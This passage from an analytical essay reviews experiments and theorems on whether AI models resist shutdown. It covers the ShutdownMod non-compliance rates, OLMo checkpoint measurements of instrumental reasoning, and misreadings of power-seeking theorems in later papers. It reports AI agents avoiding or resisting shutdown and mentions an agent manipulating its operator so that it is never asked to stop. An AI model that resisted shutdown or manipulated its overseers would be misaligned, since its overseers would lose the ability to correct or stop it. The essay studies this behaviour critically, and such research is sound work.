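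With many end states, the overall rate of shutdown avoidance would be hard to tell apart for a model that always avoided shutdown and one that chose whichever end state was worth the most. The two would differ when Off was worth the most, because only the model that chose by value would then shut down. A model that had simply learned to accept shutdown would go to Off even when it was worth the least.

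Researchers could also vary how much shutdown interferes with the goal. In the maths test, they could promise the model that another model would solve the remaining problems. This should reduce resistance if the model resists because shutdown would leave the problems unsolved, but have less effect if it resists out of a habit of finishing whatever it starts.

*ShutdownMod* contains something like this comparison. One of its six messages says that the team has cancelled the task and will not use the agent's changes. This message never explicitly tells the agent to stop, yet it had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three sets of tasks. Finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing, so we would expect this result if agents continue for the sake of the task. However, the messages also differ in other ways, so the cancellation may not explain the low rate. Without the signature check, a request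 from a human overseer had the lowest rate instead.

All these tests use goals that researchers put in the prompt. To test goals acquired in training, researchers need to know what those goals are. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their test on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals. To apply the theorems' explanation to an ordinary model, researchers would still need evidence that training had given it a goal that shutdown would frustrate.

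### Does more training increase resistance?

If training brings models closer to optimal policies, and optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, we might expect resistance to shutdown to grow as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this pattern in 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether the answers showed instrumental reasoning.

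| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting level. Earlier questionnaire results showed the opposite trend. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which more training from human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

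Neither result is a good test of the theorems. Both studies examined what models wrote, not what they did with control over a real system. The OLMo results also depend on the judge, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200. More importantly, the OLMo reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check. A model that gets closer to an optimal policy for such problems need not become more likely to avoid shutdown, because shutdown may not be an option in training. The results do count against the simple prediction that resistance rises steadily with reinforcement learning.

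### Why compliance does not refute the theorems

The theorems can still be true if a model shuts down whenever someone asks. Its goal may favour shutdown, for example if it is to follow the user's instructions, or the model may be indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. The model might also fail to notice that it could resist, or comply because it expects a grader to reward compliance, as the reward-seeking studies suggest some models might.

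Testing whether an agent complies with a shutdown request also misses part of the shutdown problem. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test. Clark likewise calls compliance weak evidence, because agents with very different motives can behave the same way.

Behaviour can, however, count against a bridging assumption. Suppose models kept accepting shutdown in tests where they clearly understood that it would ruin their assigned task, had an easy way to avoid it, and had no instruction to allow it. We could then no longer predict their behaviour by treating them as agents that care only about that task. The high rates of shutdown avoidance in the original maths test show that treating them this way predicts behaviour fairly well for some models in some conditions, but the effect of clearer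 instructions shows how easily those predictions fail.

### How later papers cite the theorems

Papers about these experiments often cite the theorems as the explanation but tend to omit their conditions. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes resistance in several laboratories' tests to instrumental convergence. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) credits Thornley with pointing out an inherent difficulty in building secure shutdown functions into systems that pursue goals. But Thornley writes in the abstract that agents that satisfy certain conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Without the conditions, a reader can't see that an agent with preferential gaps might escape the problem.

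*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is sceptical of many claims about scheming AI, but it misstates the power-seeking theorem. It says that a model can best satisfy its objective by gaining power because doing so maximises return averaged over all possible reward functions. In the theorem, however, each agent maximises the return from its own reward function. The average is part of the definition of POWER, which the agents do not maximise.

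Clark's wording is more careful but still easy to misread. *The Veto Variable* describes power-seeking as "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible" and lists three: optimal policies under symmetric distributions of rewards, learned goals under assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The proofs, by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and Kramar, cover the first two. The measurements come from POWERplay, a set of software tools for studying such incentives in simulations.

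Clark notes that the theorems concern most reward functions but not all, that Krakovna and Kramar's result is "analytic, not experimental", and that nobody has established whether advanced trained models represent shutdown as a cost. Clark also acknowledges that the fictional-company tests deliberately put models under pressure and can't show how common the behaviour is. With these caveats, the sentence is defensible. In the paper's introduction, Clark goes further, promising to show that power-seeking and several other tendencies are "measurable, predictable, and in some cases emergent properties of current systems". The three settings behind "proven or measured" don't support that claim about power-seeking in current language models, because none of them contains a language model.
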